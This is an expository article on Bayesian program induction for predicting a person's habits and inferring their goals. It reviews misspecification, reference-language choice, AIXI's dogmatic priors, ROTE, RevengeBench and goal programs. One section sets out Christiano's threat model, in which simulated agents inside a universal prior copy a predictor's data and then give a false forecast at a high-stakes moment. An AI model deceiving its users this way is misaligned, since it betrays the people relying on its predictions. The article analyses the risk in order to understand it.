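No one has a complete list of the programs that could produce a person's lunches, so every candidate is probably wrong to some extent. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. Under certain technical conditions, the posterior weight will still settle on the candidate closest to the truth, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a fairly ordinary setting in which this fails badly.

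They start with a much simpler example, which fits the lunch log well. Suppose the user picks salad or burger by tossing a coin, and the learner has only two candidates, "burger with probability 0.8" and "burger with probability 0.2", which are equally wrong. Each burger favours the first candidate by 2 bits, and each salad favours the second by the same amount. If 100 lunches include 55 burgers, the first candidate leads by 20 bits, or odds of about a million to one. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, occurs by chance more than a third of the time. The learner will therefore often be almost certain of a program that is no better than its rival.

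Misspecification also slows the learner when one candidate is better. If the user has a burger 60 per cent of the time, the 0.8 program is better, but the 0.2 program is still ahead after 50 lunches about one time in ten. If the true rate were 80 per cent, the chance would be about 2 in 100,000. The learner eventually recovers with only two candidates, but with a very large number of them, some bad candidate may always be ahead by luck.

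The main experiments of Grünwald and van Ommen use linear regression, in which each candidate predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers, called predictors, plus random noise. Only four of the 50 available predictors matter. The candidates all assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, but in the data a coin toss sets about half of the points to exactly zero in every variable, with no noise, and gives the others twice the average noise. The posterior moved to models with more and more predictors as data came in, even though the noiseless points lie exactly on the correct line. Up to 100 data points, the mixture's squared error was about three times that of the best candidate. It recovered only with much larger samples, and recovery took longer still with 100 available predictors. When the noise was equal everywhere, the same method worked very well.

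The log-loss bound held throughout. The mixture did so well on log loss because combining many complicated models gives narrow forecasts at the easy points and wide ones elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise better than any single candidate can. The individual models can all still describe the data poorly. As Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge, this doesn't matter to someone who only wants forecasts with low log loss. But a learner trying to find out what a person is like needs the individual programs to be informative, which the bound does not guarantee. Similar trouble could arise if the programs assume one noise rate for the whole week and the user is perfectly regular from Monday to Thursday but erratic on Fridays.

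Their repair, SafeBayes, is a form of tempering that sets η from the data. Choosing η by cross-validation with log loss failed badly in their regression experiments, as did the usual Bayesian methods. One version of SafeBayes instead scores each η by the average log loss of single candidates drawn from the posterior. A posterior spread over many programs that predict well only in combination scores badly, which pushes η down until the weight gathers on candidates that predict well individually.

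In the experiments with uneven noise, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy as it did with even noise, which is as good as anyone could expect when half of the points carry almost no information. With even noise, it was only slightly worse than the ordinary mixture in the main experiments. However, Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test case as "evilly chosen" and write that whether the problem arises in real data needs further study. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes applies to the average of the posteriors from all stages of the record, and it requires a limit on how strongly one observation can favour one candidate over another. A lunch learner with a noise rate of 0.1 satisfies that limit, since no lunch can favour a program by more than nine to one. But the theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and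 a person's lunches don't meet that assumption.

More data reduces the influence of the prior but generally does not remove the effect of a wrong model, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the available repairs. SafeBayes is now one of several methods for setting η. Others match η to a statistical resampling procedure, or choose it so that the learner's stated ranges contain the right value as often as they should. Jewson notes that one value of η cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. Some newer methods replace log loss, because it grows without limit as the probability forecast for an observation approaches zero, which lets a single freak observation dominate. But a different loss function has no natural scale, so the learner has to calibrate how much one observation should count.

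### The language and its constant

Every description length in these bounds is relative to a reference language. The standard reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. Take two languages, A and B, each of which can express any program. Someone can write an interpreter for B in A, a program that reads B programs and runs them. If the interpreter is c bits long, any program in B becomes a program in A by adding these c bits in front. So an object's Kolmogorov complexity in A is at most c bits more than in B, and an interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse limit. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, writes the result as

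|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| < c

where c depends on the two languages but not on the object x. Changing the language therefore changes the limit on total error by no more than a constant.

A constant can matter a great deal for one person's data, even though it hardly matters for an endless sequence. Suppose the interpreter takes up one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. A log of salads and burgers contains at most one bit a day, so 8,000 bits would take about 30 years of working lunches. The evidence that separates two particular programs accumulates even more slowly. For example, the Friday rule gains only about 165 bits a year on "always salad". Two sensible languages will often agree much more closely than the theorem guarantees.

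Changing the language can also reverse which of two programs is simpler, as with the Friday rule and the counting rule. Both rules fit ordinary weeks equally well, so the choice of language determines which meal the assistant expects after a Monday holiday.

Solomonoff accepts that the value of k depends "critically" on the reference machine, and recommends using this dependence to build in prior knowledge by giving useful concepts short definitions. Programs that use those concepts then become shorter, so the learner can make fewer errors. But people whose habits are best described with other concepts become harder to learn. If a user fasts during Ramadan, the rule takes a few bits in a language that includes the Islamic calendar, but in a language with only the Gregorian calendar it looks like a month-long lapse that comes about eleven days earlier each year. The choice of language also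 matters when the learner tries to divide a person's behaviour into a utility function and a planner.

### When the learner acts on its forecasts

A learner that only watches eventually gets evidence against a bad prior if the prior's forecasts are wrong, but one that chooses its own actions may avoid that evidence indefinitely. Leike and Hutter studied this problem for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which plans its actions using a universal mixture over possible environments. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. There is no invariance theorem for agents like this, and Leike and Hutter construct two bad reference languages to show what can happen.

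The first language makes every action look equally good to an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps (its lifetime), because the mixture's forecasts over those steps don't depend on the agent's actions. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction is unnatural, because the shortest program in the language has to be longer than the agent's lifetime.

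The second, the *dogmatic prior*, seems more worrying. It can be built around any computable policy, such as always ordering salad. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and this environment has 95 per cent of the weight, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most about 0.05, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every other environment. An assistant that expects more than this from ordering salad will keep ordering it. It will never learn that the penalty doesn't exist, because an assistant that orders only salad would observe the same things with or without the penalty, so the posterior weight of the false hypothesis never falls.

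Adding deliberate exploration helps, as Leike and Hutter note, and so does a planner that is optimistic about untried actions. The assistant could also ask the user questions, and some learners have bounds on how many they need. Watching the user would work in this example too, since seeing them enjoy a burger one Friday would refute the idea that anything but salad leads to disaster.

### Programs that contain agents

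Leike and Hutter built their bad priors deliberately. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that an ordinary reference language could cause trouble without anyone intending it. The universal prior gives some weight to every program, including short programs that simulate entire universes with simple laws. Some of these universes might contain intelligent beings. These beings could work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions, and that one of its candidate programs simulates their universe and reads symbols from a particular place in it. By controlling that place, they could write a sequence that matches a predictor's data, then change it when a false forecast would serve their aims.

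This matters only if their program gets more weight than an honest explanation of the same data. Christiano gives a reason to think it might. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and then pick out the one camera or log that supplies the data, which may take a great many bits. The simulated beings' program also has to specify a universe and a place to read from. But the beings can concentrate on the data streams that somebody is using for important decisions, so they may need fewer bits to pick out the right one. If their program is shorter, it could hold most of the posterior weight while making exactly the same forecasts as the honest one.

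The bound on log loss limits how often this can work. Suppose the beings' program starts 20 bits ahead, with a million times the honest program's weight. Each time it gives probability 0.01 to an event that happens and that the honest program gave 0.99, its lead shrinks by 6.6 bits, so about three such forecasts use up the lead. But the bound is the same whatever the stakes, and a single false forecast might be enough if the predictor is used to make a decision that cannot be reversed.

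Another reply is that simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation. A *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, penalises running time as well as length. Roughly, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, so a program that needs 2³⁰⁰ steps is penalised by about 300 bits. This gives simulated universes much less weight than quick approximations of the person's behaviour. It also penalises the intended explanation if that requires simulating physics, and it weakens the guarantee for any policy that takes a long time to compute.

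Christiano's argument also depends on a comparison of program lengths that nobody can calculate. The beings would have to guess the predictor's reference language, and it is unclear how many bits they would save overall. The argument is therefore more a reason to distrust the idealised prior than a prediction about any existing learner. A grammar of short rules about weekdays and salads can't describe a universe, but a search over very powerful programs might include hypotheses that do. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a filter for such hypotheses as part of a method for inferring what people want.

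### Whose idea of simplicity?

The proof of the log-loss bound uses length only to set the weights. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows more generally that if the true program has prior weight w, the expected extra loss is at most ln(1/w), however that weight was chosen. A prior that gave the Friday rule a weight of one eighth would reduce its limit from 12 bits to 3. But the weights can add up to at most one, so with infinitely many candidates, most must get very little. Length is one way to decide which programs get more, and it works well only if the people being observed tend to have habits that short programs in the chosen language can describe.

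The universal prior excludes the least, but no working learner can compute it, and its usual reference languages come from the theory of computation. Most implemented systems use a *probabilistic grammar*, which builds a program through a series of choices, each with a fixed probability. The program's prior weight is the product of these probabilities, so a choice among four equally likely options adds two bits to the description length. The designer decides which operations the grammar contains and how probable they are, so a short program is one that the designer found natural. The search is much easier than under the universal prior, but policies outside the grammar have zero weight, and the bound does not cover them.

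A language model can also supply the weights. It assigns a probability to each piece of a program's text, given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the program's prior weight. Idioms that are common in the training data get high probabilities, which is equivalent to having short descriptions. This measure of simplicity is probably closer to ordinary human concepts than one based on a Turing machine, and the designer doesn't have to list those concepts. But habits that people rarely write about, or describe in languages with little training data, may count as complicated only because they are rare in the data.

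Experiments can also measure what people themselves expect. Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018), in *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*, showed 77 participants animations of a robot that walks across a grid of blocks and switches on lights. The participants wrote programs to reproduce the robot's moves, and earned a bonus for coming close to the program that had produced them. A program could store a sequence of moves as a subroutine and call it repeatedly, so many different programs produced the same moves. In one example, a person's program had 33 instructions and an automatically generated one had 26. The study's length-only prior makes the shorter program about 1,100 times as probable.

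Ho and colleagues then tested whether different priors could tell the participants' programs from randomly generated ones that produced the same moves. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. A prior with twelve structural features succeeded in all five tests, while one based only on length failed in all five. The participants' programs were longer than the random ones, with a short main program that called a few fairly long subroutines. This does not mean that people prefer long programs, because the random programs came from a restricted set without padding or useless subroutines, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found that people favour shorter solutions. Still, among fairly compact programs, length alone was a poor guide to how people interpret others' behaviour.

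That evidence concerns what observers expect, which may differ from what produces the observed person's behaviour. It is most useful when a person is deliberately showing the learner what to do and relies on being understood in the usual way. It also averages over people, as if everyone had the same idea of simplicity.

More recent evidence suggests that they don't. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), Zhou, Nagy and colleagues had 96 participants learn melodies, recall them and predict how they would continue. When people misremembered a passage, they most often replaced it with something that a simpler program could generate. These simplifications were about five times as common as errors that repeated earlier notes.

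The researchers compared five models of what the participants were doing. In the model that best fit 53 of the 96 participants, a learner stores useful pieces of program in a library, with one part for the current melody and another for pieces that carry over to later melodies. Reusing a stored piece takes only a short reference, so a passage becomes simpler to describe if the learner has met something like it before. A model with a single shared library was best for 21 participants, and a fixed probabilistic grammar was best for 17. Models based on repetition or memorised chunks were best for the remaining five.

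If habits work like melodies, the right reference language for a person depends partly on that person's history. Someone who has spent years planning meals around training sessions may have a short description for a pattern that looks irregular to everyone else. A learner could in principle build up a library for each user, and the bound would apply with the new weights from then on. But generalising from melodies to everyday choices is a large step, and even for melodies the model left most of the variation between people unexplained. Across participants, the correlation between its predicted and the actual error rates for the continuations was only 0.23.

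## How well does it work with real programs and real people?

A practical learner can weight only the programs it has found, so it needs a good search. Systems built since 2019 can find useful programs from a few demonstrations or about twenty observed actions, and they predict simple routines better than most of the methods they were compared with. They do less well when the behaviour serves a goal. Most of the behaviour in these tests came from scripted agents or from people acting out routines that experimenters gave them, so the tests are weak evidence about how the method would handle a person's own choices.

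### Searching through programs

The simplest search tests every program from shortest to longest. There are up to 2ᴸ programs of L bits or fewer, so this search finds the 12-bit Friday rule within about 4,000 tries. Finding a 50-bit program could take 36 years at a million tries a second. Nearly all programs of that length are useless for predicting lunch, so practical searches are designed to avoid testing most of them.

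One way is to start with any program and keep making small random edits. This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to compute in full. Suppose that after two weeks of the lunch log the search has reached "always salad", and a random edit turns it into the Friday rule. Each program's score is its prior times its likelihood. If the edited program has a higher score, the search always moves to it. If the score is lower, the search moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, here 0.63. (The full method also corrects for edits that are more likely in one direction than in the other.) Over a long run, the search spends time at each program in proportion to that program's posterior weight. It never has to compute Z, the sum of the scores of all candidates, because Z cancels out of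 the ratio.

Correa and colleagues used this method to find programs for their two-option gambling task. For each value of β they ran five separate searches of 500,000 steps. An edit could regrow part of a program, swap two of its inputs, or insert or delete a piece. Their score used reward, but the search works the same way with a likelihood instead. The resulting programs can be hard to read. For example, the program for repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss uses list positions where most programmers would write "if", because that version was more probable under the grammar.

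Searching by small edits can fail when the only programs between two good ones are bad. For instance, getting from the Friday rule to the rule that counts salads might involve several half-finished programs that predict lunches badly, which the search would rarely accept. Starting several searches in different places helps, but doesn't guarantee that any will find the better program in a reasonable time.

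Whatever the search method, the learner ends up with a finite list of programs and rescales their weights to sum to one. A weight of 0.98 means only that a program has much more weight than the others on the list. The bound on log loss doesn't cover programs the search missed or policies outside the grammar.

### Learning games from a few demonstrations

Silver and colleagues made the search much faster by splitting each policy into two levels. Their six games take place on grids of varying size, and every action is a click on one cell. The lower level consists of small programs called feature detectors. Each one returns true or false for a possible click, depending, for example, on whether the cell to its right is empty. The upper level combines these results with "and", "or" and "not" to determine which clicks the policy allows. If it allows several, the policy picks one at random.

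Each policy's prior weight comes from a probabilistic grammar, and the grammar's treatment of distance shows how much a designer can build into such a prior. It gives the number 1 a probability of 0.99, and each later number a hundredth of the probability of the one before. Every extra cell of distance therefore adds 6.6 bits, so a rule about a neighbouring cell counts as far simpler than one about a cell three squares away. (A separate operation can scan a whole line of cells more cheaply.)

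The search adds detectors one at a time, starting with the most probable. After each addition, it treats the demonstrated clicks as positive examples and all other possible clicks in the same positions as negative ones. A small fraction of the negative examples are usually wrong, because another click might have been just as good. A standard decision-tree learning algorithm then looks for a combination of detectors that separates the two groups. It runs five times with different random seeds, and the search adds each resulting policy to the mixture if it scores well enough.

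The two-level search is much faster than searching through whole policies. In the game of Nim, players take matchsticks from two columns, and a winning policy needs six detectors. There are more than 13 billion candidate policies, and a search through them failed to find a winning one in six hours. The two-level search found one in about a second on a laptop, after trying fewer than 100 detectors. It found winning policies for all six games after trying at most 10,000 detectors.

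With five or fewer demonstrations, the system could learn a policy that won every test game. Silver and colleagues also trained neural networks on two of the games, and these needed between 100 and 5,000 demonstrations to win every time.

They then tested how much the simplicity prior contributed. When they gave every policy the same prior weight, the system won only four of nine test games in a chess endgame and seven of nine in a chasing game. It still won every test in the other four games. A prior that counted the detectors but ignored their sizes did better on those two games and worse on another. So the full prior helped, though with nine tests per game the exact differences are uncertain. All these versions presumably still tried simple detectors first, so the comparison may understate the value of simplicity.

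Another experiment on Nim varied the noise rate that the learner assumed, from zero to one, while the demonstrations included a random click with probability 0.2. At zero, the learner found no policy consistent with the demonstrations and performed badly. At very high rates, it chose policies that were too simple and treated everything they missed as noise. Rates far below the true 0.2 worked well, which is surprising because a low rate can make a learner add an exception for each accidental click. One likely reason is that an exception for a single click would take several detectors in this grammar, so it would usually add more bits than it saved. Silver and colleagues suggest that a noise rate helps mainly by letting the learner keep policies that match the demonstrations nearly but not perfectly.

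These experiments show that a prior over programs can replace a lot of data. They are weaker evidence about inferring preferences, because the demonstrators were experts playing winning moves and the learned policy was judged by whether it also won. A lunch assistant can't be judged that way, and the user's habits may not be the best way to achieve any goal.

### Asking a language model for programs

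The two-level search works only in a small language designed for the task. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, instead use a language model to write candidate programs in Python. Their system, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), is based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, knowing how people cross roads is usually enough to predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing, even without knowing where that person is going.

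ROTE predicts the next action as follows:

1. A language model reads the observed situations and actions and writes 30 Python programs that might have produced them. The prompt asks for short, deterministic programs that switch between a few internal states, such as looking for a block and carrying one.
2. Each program starts with a weight equal to the probability that the language model gave to its text.
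3. ROTE runs each program on the observed situations. If the program predicted the action taken, that action gets probability 1 − ε. The other possible actions share the remaining ε equally.
4. ROTE uses these probabilities to turn the starting weights into posterior weights.
5. The language model writes replacements for programs that fit very badly. In the main experiments, these were programs that got none of 20 actions right.
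6. The k programs with the highest weights vote on the next action, each in proportion to its weight.

The reweighting and replacement make this a form of *sequential Monte Carlo*, which keeps a population of weighted guesses and updates it as evidence arrives. The evidence can build up quickly. With six possible actions and a noise rate of 0.1, a program assigns probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.02 to each of the others. Each time one program is right and another is wrong, the odds shift towards the right one by a factor of 45, or 5.5 bits. In the lunch log, where there are only two meals to choose from, the shift is 3.17 bits.

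The starting weight is not quite a prior in the usual sense, because the language model has the observed actions in its input when it writes a program. The probability it gives to the program's text therefore already depends partly on how well the program seems to fit those actions. Multiplying by the likelihood then counts some of the evidence twice, much as a learner with η above one does.

ROTE also has no explicit length penalty, though longer programs still tend to start with less weight. Jha and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the programs were shorter, which they take as support for Solomonoff's idea. They could be right, but simple behaviour is easier both to predict and to describe briefly, so the correlation doesn't show that shortness itself improved the predictions.

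### Predicting scripted agents and people

The main tests took place in a small grid world where an agent can walk around walls and carry coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for the agent and gave ROTE no access to them. Some scripts only followed a route, such as a clockwise patrol along the outer wall. Others planned a path to achieve a goal, such as carrying a green block to a corner. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories of 50 steps for each script, or 50,000 actions in total.

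In the first human study, ten people acted out each script from a description, without seeing the code, for 30 steps at a time. Another test used a household simulator in which language-model agents did chores such as tidying away toys. The task was to predict which of 19 tools, such as exploring a room or picking something up, the agent would use next.

One of the rival methods prompts a language model for the next action. Another, AutoToM, is a kind of *inverse planning* that uses a language model to generate possible goals and beliefs, then works out which action would follow from them. Jha and colleagues tried all these methods with three fairly small language models. The table gives each method's best accuracy next to the accuracy expected from random guessing.

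| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Language model alone | Inverse planning | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People acting out scripts, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

The comparison slightly favours ROTE, because its figures are the best of several versions. With ROTE's main language model, the versions predicted people's actions with 30 to 33 per cent accuracy. That is about twice the score for guessing, while the two rival methods in the table did no better than guessing. Longer forecasts are hard because each wrong step can put the predicted agent in the wrong place for the next one.

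*Behaviour cloning*, which trains a neural network to copy actions directly, was also significantly less accurate than ROTE in all these tests. In the grid world it had the advantage of training on hundreds of other trajectories from the same scripts.

The inverse-planning result needs more caution because AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which looks more like a failure to run properly than a failure to infer goals. The comparison therefore shows that ROTE beat this implementation with small language models, but it is not good evidence that behaviour programs predict better than goal programs in general.

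Jha and colleagues also compared ROTE with 25 people, who saw the first 20 steps of an agent's play and predicted the next five actions. The people had already seen three other recordings of the same agent, which ROTE had not. ROTE matched them overall. On the scripted agents, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31 for the next action and 0.17 for several actions), though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

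The average doesn't show a difference between tasks that matters for inferring preferences. ROTE predicted repetitive scripts, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", better than people did. People were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and also at predicting the clockwise patrol. Recognising the goal probably helps with the blocks, because an observer who knows where they go can predict the route to an untouched block. The patrol doesn't fit this explanation, since it has no obvious goal.

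ROTE might have succeeded partly by exploiting repetition. Its accuracy correlated only 0.06 with how often an agent repeated an action, but 0.30 with how often the agent returned to an earlier state. Jha and colleagues call both correlations extremely low. The second is low, but repetition could still explain some of the result.

A larger limitation is that everyone in the first study was acting out an assigned script. A short program for each routine already existed, and the only uncertainty was how faithfully people would follow it. Someone choosing lunch may not be following any short program, so the method could do worse than 33 per cent on that kind of behaviour. But choosing lunch involves fewer options, and an assistant usually has to predict only one lunch at a time.

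### New maps, fewer programs and tighter rules

A rule that describes a routine should keep working when the surroundings change. To test this, Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour on one map, then moved the agent to another. ROTE predicted the next ten actions with the same programs and weights. It was less accurate than on the original map, but significantly more accurate than all the other methods. A program that turns right at a wall can run on any map with walls, but a table of past positions would be useless on a new map. Similarly, the Friday rule would still work if the user moved to a different office with a similar canteen.

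Reusing the programs also saves time. ROTE is slower than behaviour cloning or asking a language model directly when predicting a single action, because it has to write 30 programs first. Once the programs exist, it can run them for many further steps in very little time.

Replacing bad programs improved early predictions when ROTE had only a few candidates. The benefit faded with more candidates, apparently because the first batch already included a useful program. Accuracy did not differ noticeably whether ROTE combined the best thirty programs, the best ten, or used only the best one. This fits the modest gain from averaging that Silver and colleagues reported. After 20 actions, one program or several that agree probably have most of the weight. These tests also score only the predicted action, not the estimate of how likely it is. An assistant would need that estimate to decide whether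 to check with the user.

Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow a fixed set of internal states. In the household simulator, strict rules reduced accuracy from 54 to 44 per cent with the main language model. They concluded that predictions about people worked best with a moderate amount of structure. But for ten-step predictions with the same model, the three levels of structure scored 30, 31 and 30 per cent, with standard errors of about two points, so the advantage of moderate structure is not well established.

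One of ROTE's sample programs for the household simulator chooses "Explore" whenever that tool is available, and otherwise goes through a short list of other tools. Nothing in it refers to the chore the agent was doing. Jha and colleagues claim only to predict actions. They suggest that a model of someone's dispositions to act might amount to a model of their beliefs, but say further research is needed on whether ROTE's programs match the way people reason about other minds.

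### Reconstructing a hidden program

Observation alone may never distinguish the Friday rule from the rule that counts salads, but an experiment such as closing the canteen one Monday would do so within a week. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use experiments to reconstruct a hidden program from its behaviour. The benchmark contains 75 programs of 29 to 443 lines, which language models wrote for earlier tournaments. There are 15 programs for each of five games, including poker and a contest between snakes on a grid.

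In each of five rounds, the learner watches the hidden program play 20 opponents and then has up to 30 steps to improve its own version. It can also write up to five opponents, called *probes*, that draw the hidden program into informative situations. The benchmark then measures the average distance, from 0 to 1, between the two programs' actions in the same situations, taken from games the learner has not seen. Where it makes sense, a near miss counts as partly right. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a much smaller error than folding.

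Twelve language models closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the distance between a simple starting program and the hidden one. One of them, GPT-5.5, closed 83 per cent with a more elaborate coding tool and more time to reason. So language models can recover much of the behaviour of fairly long programs, although other language models wrote these programs and may have used idioms that are easy for a language model to guess.

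Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probes. Probes reduced the average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, but changed it by at most 0.01 for the other three. Designing a useful probe takes some thought. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive for a long time and so produce a wide range of situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

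The benchmark also includes a simplified version of Bayesian inference over programs, which Rahmani and colleagues based on ROTE. After a single round of watching, a language model writes five programs in separate sessions. Each session gets a different random selection of the matches and a different hint, such as to look for simple if-then rules. The method then submits the program with the highest score:

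score = −10 × D − 0.01 × c

Here D is the average distance from the hidden program's actions, and c is the program's length in hundreds of lines. A hundred extra lines lower the score only as much as an extra 0.001 of distance, so length does little more than break ties. A simplicity prior would normally penalize a hundred lines by hundreds of bits or more. Because D is an average, fit also doesn't gain influence over length as the number of observations grows, whereas it does in the usual scoring formula.

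With GPT-5, the Bayesian method ended at an average distance of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for repeated revision without probes. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.28 and 0.23, although the Bayesian method did best of all the methods in one of the five games. The other two models failed to produce valid code within the single round.

This is not a fair test of mixtures against revision, because the Bayesian method saw one round of matches instead of five, had no later chance to correct its programs, and submitted one winner instead of a weighted average. But the result suggests that good candidates matter more than careful weighting when the hidden program is long, since no choice of weights will help if none of the five attempts is close. A natural improvement would be to revise several programs in parallel and weight them afterwards.

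An imperfect reconstruction can still be useful. In a further experiment with four of the games, Rahmani and colleagues asked language models to write programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs. The models' programs won more often when the models had the reconstructed code than when they had only the rules, and most often when they had the original code. To help here, a reconstruction only needs to behave like the original, and many quite different programs may do so.

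People would be harder to investigate this way. The hidden programs in the benchmark were fixed, so testing did not change them, but an office worker who noticed that the canteen kept closing on Mondays might well change their lunch habits permanently.

### Programs and descriptions for what people want

These systems all search for behaviour programs. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) studied goal programs instead. Participants explored a virtual version of a child's bedroom with toys in it, then invented a single-player game with a scoring rule, such as throwing balls into a bin. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into programs that take a record of what a player did and return a score.

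The researchers broke the game programs into structures and ignored which object was involved, so holding a ball and holding a block counted as the same structure. Five structures accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, while 63 of the 126 appeared only once. This suggests that a simplicity prior for goals should include the common structures, which a grammar could give short descriptions. But a new goal may well include a structure that no previous goal contained, which would make its description much longer.

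Davidson and colleagues also built a system that generates new games. It scores a program on 89 features, including its size, whether it has redundant parts and whether its parts belong together. The system learned the importance of each feature by comparing the participants' games with randomly damaged copies. An evolutionary search then made random changes to programs and kept the best one of each kind. Drawing programs directly from the grammar worked much worse. Two of the features that helped estimated whether a game was physically feasible. Length and grammar alone would miss most of this common sense, which the participants clearly used when they threw balls and stacked blocks but never tried to stack balls.

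A hundred people then rated the results. Their ratings did not differ significantly between participants' games and generated games of the same kinds. Generated games of kinds that no participant had proposed scored about 1.4 points lower than participants' games on a five-point scale of how human-like they seemed. So the system did fairly well on the kinds of goals that participants proposed but was less reliable on other kinds. A prior built this way could have the same weakness for a user with unusual goals.

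Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, but their study did not do this. They already have software that can score a recorded session against a given goal. They note that some goals, such as doing well in school, are hard to turn into programs, and suggest representing these with a distribution over several programs instead of a single one.

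A system can also describe preferences in words. *PREDICT*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, presents a method from Apple for cases where a language model's account of a user's preferences is too general. The method refines the inferred preferences repeatedly, splits them into components and checks them against several examples of behaviour. In the lunch log, this might mean replacing "likes healthy food" with separate claims about salad, weekdays and burgers, then checking each claim against other weeks. The method improved on existing ones by 66.2 per cent in a grid world and 41.0 per cent in text-based tasks. Checking against several examples does part of what a likelihood does, because it can expose a preference that fits only one occasion.

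A learner still has to attach a planner to each goal program or written preference to weight it by how well it fits a person's choices. Planning for thousands of candidates can take far more computation than running thousands of scripts.

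## How can a learner get from what a person does to what the person wants?

A learner can infer goals with the same arithmetic it uses for habits. Each candidate is now a utility function U that is L bits long, and its likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational person with that utility function would have made the observed choices. "Roughly rational" usually means that the person picks the best available option, apart from random mistakes.

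Suppose the canteen discounts burgers on Fridays, so that a burger costs less than a salad on that day only. The goal "pay as little as possible" then predicts the whole lunch log. It might take 8 bits to write, compared with 12 for the Friday rule, because the learner can look up the prices and the program doesn't have to mention Friday. If the discount moves to Wednesday, the goal program predicts a burger on Wednesday and a salad on Friday. If the user orders these, the goal program gains 6.3 bits a week over the Friday rule at a noise rate of 0.1.

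Sezener proposed a general framework for estimating a person's values from their behaviour, as a step towards giving superintelligent machines goals that match human ones. In the same year, Oesterheld used Bayes' rule to infer the goals of any physical object. But behaviour is sometimes better described as a habit than as the pursuit of a goal, and Orseau and colleagues worked out how a learner could decide between the two descriptions.

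### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues put half of the prior on a mixture of devices (input-output rules) and half on a mixture of agents (goals with a planner attached). Let D be the probability that the device mixture gives to the observed actions, and let G be the probability that the agent mixture gives to them. Since both mixtures start with the same weight,

P(agent) = G ÷ (D + G)

If G is eight times D, the system is an agent with probability 8/9. This probability is subjective because it depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and the starting weight of each. The half-and-half prior also penalizes goals only for the length of their utility function, not for the length of the planner.

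Besides the thermostat and the go program, the paper uses Dennett's example of a falling stone. Someone could claim that the stone wants to reach the ground, but this goal doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. Newton's laws predict the curve directly, so the stone is easier to describe as a device.

The go program should be the clearest case of an agent, but the device mixture can also describe it briefly if it contains every program, as it does under Solomonoff's prior. One of those programs finds the best move by searching every possible continuation of the game, and it is short, though it would take absurdly long to run. In general, describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, roughly the length of a planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a speed prior for devices, which gives slow programs very little weight. But the agent mixture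 still has no penalty for planning time, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, from 2⁻ᴸ to 2⁻²ᴸ.

The doubling seems rather arbitrary, because nothing in the argument requires a factor of two. The penalty also applies to genuine goals, not just contrived ones, so if a person's real goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, the doubling would add another 1,000 bits to its penalty. The experiments don't test this correction, because they use only four goals and give them equal weight.

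### Six paths through a grid

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses its path, and the learner must judge whether the triangle is heading for a balloon or just reacting to what is in front of it.

A device responds to the kind of cell it faces (one of six) and its own last move (one of four). That makes 24 situations and nearly 300 trillion rules that assign one move to each situation. The device mixture covers all of these rules, and noisy versions of them, by learning separate move probabilities for each situation. The agent mixture contains one goal for each balloon. For each goal, the learner works out the best moves from every square and counts how many of the triangle's moves were among the best. It then uses the learned-noise formula to average over all noise rates.

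The table gives the number of bits each mixture needs to encode the moves, so lower is better.

| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | about 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 0.999 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 120.5 | 103.9 | about 1 |
| Turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | about 0 |
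| Towards the magenta balloon, then the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 | about 1 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 0.08 |

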